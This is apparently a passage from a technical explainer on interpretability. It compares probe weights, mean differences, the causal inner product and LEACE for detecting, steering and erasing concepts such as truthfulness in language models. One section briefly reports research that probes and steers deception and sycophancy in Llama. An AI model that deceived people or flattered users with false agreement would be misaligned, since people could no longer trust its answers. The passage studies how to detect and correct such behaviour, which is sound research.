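In Gemma, the mean difference detected truthfulness barely better than chance, at 60%, but still steered it. Sadeghi and Becker think this mean difference contains a large component that neither detects nor steers truthfulness. Such a component adds noise to a probe's output, while in steering it mostly adds unwanted changes that count toward the side-effect limit.

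### How general the split is

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment at ten layers of each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions were. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where steering with the mean difference had almost no effect. Their criterion allowed the two ranges to overlap, but they didn't overlap in 55 of the combinations. This is good evidence that detection and steering work best with different directions, though it comes from only three models and two concepts.

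Which direction steers best is less settled. The researchers also tried rotating the hidden state towards a direction instead of adding a vector. In the four cases where rotation reached the same side effect, the split appeared again. But for truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen, intermediate directions beat the mean difference by 73% and 40% under rotation. These directions had an advantage in the comparison because rotating towards them acted more strongly on the task than on neutral text.

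The probe did nearly as well as the mean difference on a third concept, whether the model can answer a question. Steering towards "unknown" made the models decline to answer more of the questions on which they had given wrong and inconsistent answers. The increase was 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma with the mean difference, and 32, 28 and 18 with the probe. Cross-validation had chosen a more regularised probe here than for truthfulness, and its direction was closer to the mean difference.

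### When the filter and the mean difference coincide

The weights of the 150 probes in the previous section had median cosine similarities of only 0.30 and 0.23 to their patterns. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compared logistic regression weights with the mean difference at every layer of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B and found much closer agreement.

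| Concept | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Honesty | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The filter of a linear discriminant points in the same direction as the mean difference only if noise along that direction is uncorrelated with noise in perpendicular directions.

Logistic regression with an L2 penalty can agree with the mean difference for another reason. If yᵢ is the label of example i (1 or 0), pᵢ the predicted probability of the label 1 and C a constant that is larger for a weaker penalty, the fitted weights satisfy

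w = C · Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)hᵢ

The sum adds the hidden states with the concept and subtracts those without it, each scaled by the model's remaining error on that state. If the errors are about equal, w points along the mean difference. This happens when the penalty is so strong that all predictions stay near 0.5. If a few borderline examples have much larger errors than the rest, w turns towards whatever separates those examples.

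Herbster and colleagues explain their lower figure for Qwen in a similar way. They say its honest and dishonest states overlapped more, so training rotated the classifier's boundary to classify more of them correctly. Their task also helps to explain the high figures. The training examples were responses to system prompts with opposite instructions, and the researchers averaged the hidden states over each response, so the honest and dishonest averages were mostly far apart. The 150 probes had the harder task of predicting whether a single hidden state would help a model reach the right answer.

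When the filter and the mean difference have a cosine similarity of 0.94 or more, the choice between them should matter little, because a push along the filter goes at least 94% as far along the mean difference. At 0.30, it goes only 30% as far. Herbster and colleagues suggest that logistic regression may be preferable when the classes are hard to separate. This makes sense for detection, but Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness results mostly count against using logistic regression for steering.

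### When steering does not change what the model does

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) tested three concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. For deception and awareness that the stakes are high, logistic regression detected the concept best on new kinds of data, but the mean difference steered best. For sycophancy, here agreeing with a user's false claim, a mean difference detected best and a version of logistic regression steered best.

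The data may explain this reversal. The sycophantic and candid replies differed mostly in their last word, but the mean difference used for steering was averaged over all the words in a reply. The successful logistic regression had learned to focus on the word that differed. The researchers didn't steer with the last-token mean difference, which was the better detector, so they can't say whether the method or the averaging caused the reversal.

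They also measured steering in two ways, which often gave different results. In one test, the steered model judged whether a conversation had high stakes. Steering with the mean difference at twice the natural strength shifted this judgement by 1.34 times the usual gap between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. In the other test, the steered model continued the conversation and another model rated the result from 1 to 10. The average rating rose only from 1.67 to 2.38, so steering hardly affected what the model wrote.

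The mean difference can also fail completely. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven small language models that had answered trivia questions incorrectly. They call their direction "probe-derived", but computed it as a difference between class means. Steering at six strengths in each model corrected none of the answers. They changed the hidden state at only one layer and one token position, so a broader intervention might have done more. A simpler reason to expect failure is that a direction shared by all wrong answers can't contain the particular fact each question asks for.

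Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs that predict such failures. He computed mean differences for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 and found that the effect of steering varied a lot from one prompt to another. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose example pairs all differed in similar directions, and for those whose two classes were well separated along the mean difference. Both properties are easy to check before steering. They indicate whether a single vector describes the concept well, but not which directions the later layers use.

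Researchers can avoid this guesswork by learning a direction from the effects of interventions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction by gradient descent until changing the hidden state along it has the desired effect on the output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses DAS as a reference for judging probes. In one test, the researchers took two prompts, one about a person born in the 1920s and one about a person born in the 1980s. They copied the component of the second prompt's hidden state along a candidate direction into the first prompt's hidden state, then checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the 1980s. Copying a component from a real hidden state keeps the change at a natural size. The paper concludes that unregularised probes favour directions that do badly in such tests, which agrees with the weak steering at the probe end of Sadeghi and Becker's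 family.

### The causal inner product

We know exactly how a language model uses its last-layer hidden state h. It gives each word in its vocabulary the score γᵀh, where γ is the word's vector. The difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" is therefore a filter for gender, because its product with h is the difference between the two words' scores. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, ask which vector we should add to h to change gender without changing anything else.

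Suppose the filter for gender is (1, 0) and the filter for language is (1, 1). Adding the gender filter (1, 0) to h raises both the gender score and the language score by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the language score unchanged. The vector (1, −1) is the gender pattern that satisfies the condition WᵀA = I from the theorem for several outputs, under which each filter gives 1 when applied to its own pattern and 0 when applied to the others.

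Park and colleagues obtain such vectors by changing how we measure angles. The ordinary inner product of two filters u and v is uᵀv. They replace it with uᵀMv, where they choose the matrix M so that concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, become perpendicular. They call this a causal inner product, and multiplying a filter by M gives its steering vector. In the example,

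M = [1, −1; −1, 2]

The gender filter then becomes M(1, 0) = (1, −1), as required, and the new inner product of the two filters is zero. For a real model, the paper estimates M as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors.

Park and colleagues' method, like the conversion from weights to patterns, turns a reading vector into one that we can add to the hidden state. The conversion multiplies the reading vector by the covariance of the hidden states, while their method multiplies it by the inverse covariance of the vectors that read those states. The two methods give the same direction for every concept only if these matrices are proportional, which isn't guaranteed.

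The difference between reading and steering vectors also matters when we carry a concept from one model to another. Suppose the second model's hidden states are h′ = Mh, where M is now any invertible matrix. A steering vector a moves along with the states and becomes Ma. A filter w has to become (M⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same output. Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps between their three models, using a separately fitted reverse map in place of the inverse. The transferred probes achieved 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probes. The transferred mean differences had 44% to 93% of the steering effect of its own mean differences. When they transferred Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness to LLaMA and Qwen as if it were a probe, it no longer steered towards truthfulness. When they transferred it as a steering vector, its effect was 62% and 69% as strong as that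 of the models' own mean differences.

### Erasing a concept

The simplest way to erase a concept is to choose a direction v and remove each hidden state's component along it:

h′ = h − v(vᵀh) / (vᵀv)

In the Gaussian example, we might choose the filter (1, 2), since it detects the concept best. The mean difference (3, 0) then becomes

(3, 0) − (3 / 5) · (1, 2) = (2.4, −1.2)

The probe's output is now zero for every state, but the class averages still differ. A new probe with weights (2, −1) would be wrong only about 10% of the time, compared with 1% for the original probe before the erasure. If we remove the mean difference instead, only the second neuron is left, and its distribution is the same in both classes, so no probe could do better than chance.

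In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed removing a probe's direction, training a new probe on what remains, removing its direction too, and repeating until no probe works. In the Gaussian example, the second round would remove (2, −1), the only direction left. This erases the concept, but it also erases everything else in the two neurons.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, avoids this waste. A linear classifier trained by a standard method can't use a concept if every neuron has zero covariance with the concept's label, and for a concept with two classes this means that the class averages are equal. Among all the linear edits that achieve this, LEACE finds the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by the average squared distance. For a concept with two classes and centred hidden states, the edit is

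h′ = h − Δμ(wᵀh) / (wᵀΔμ), with w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

So LEACE uses the filter to estimate how much of the concept is present, and subtracts that amount along the mean difference. In the Gaussian example, the filter's output is x₁ + 2x₂, and subtracting it from the first neuron leaves (−2x₂, x₂). This is the noise term of the forward model we derived for this filter. The average squared change is 2.67, compared with 3.27 when we remove the component along the mean difference, because LEACE keeps the part of x₁ that is predictable from x₂.

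LEACE guarantees only that linear classifiers can't detect the concept. After the edit, the two classes have equal averages, but if one varies more than the other, a nonlinear classifier or a later layer of the network can still tell them apart. This doesn't happen in the Gaussian example, where the two distributions become identical. A later layer might also recover the concept from tokens that the edit didn't change.

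Erasure also depends on the examples used to compute the mean difference. In the previous section, a concept that moved the hidden state by (1, 0) had a mean difference of (1, 0.8), because most of the examples with the concept shared a topic. Removing the component along (1, 0.8) prevents a linear probe from reading the label in those examples. But the concept still moves the edited state by about (0.39, −0.49), so a probe trained on examples with balanced topics could still detect it.
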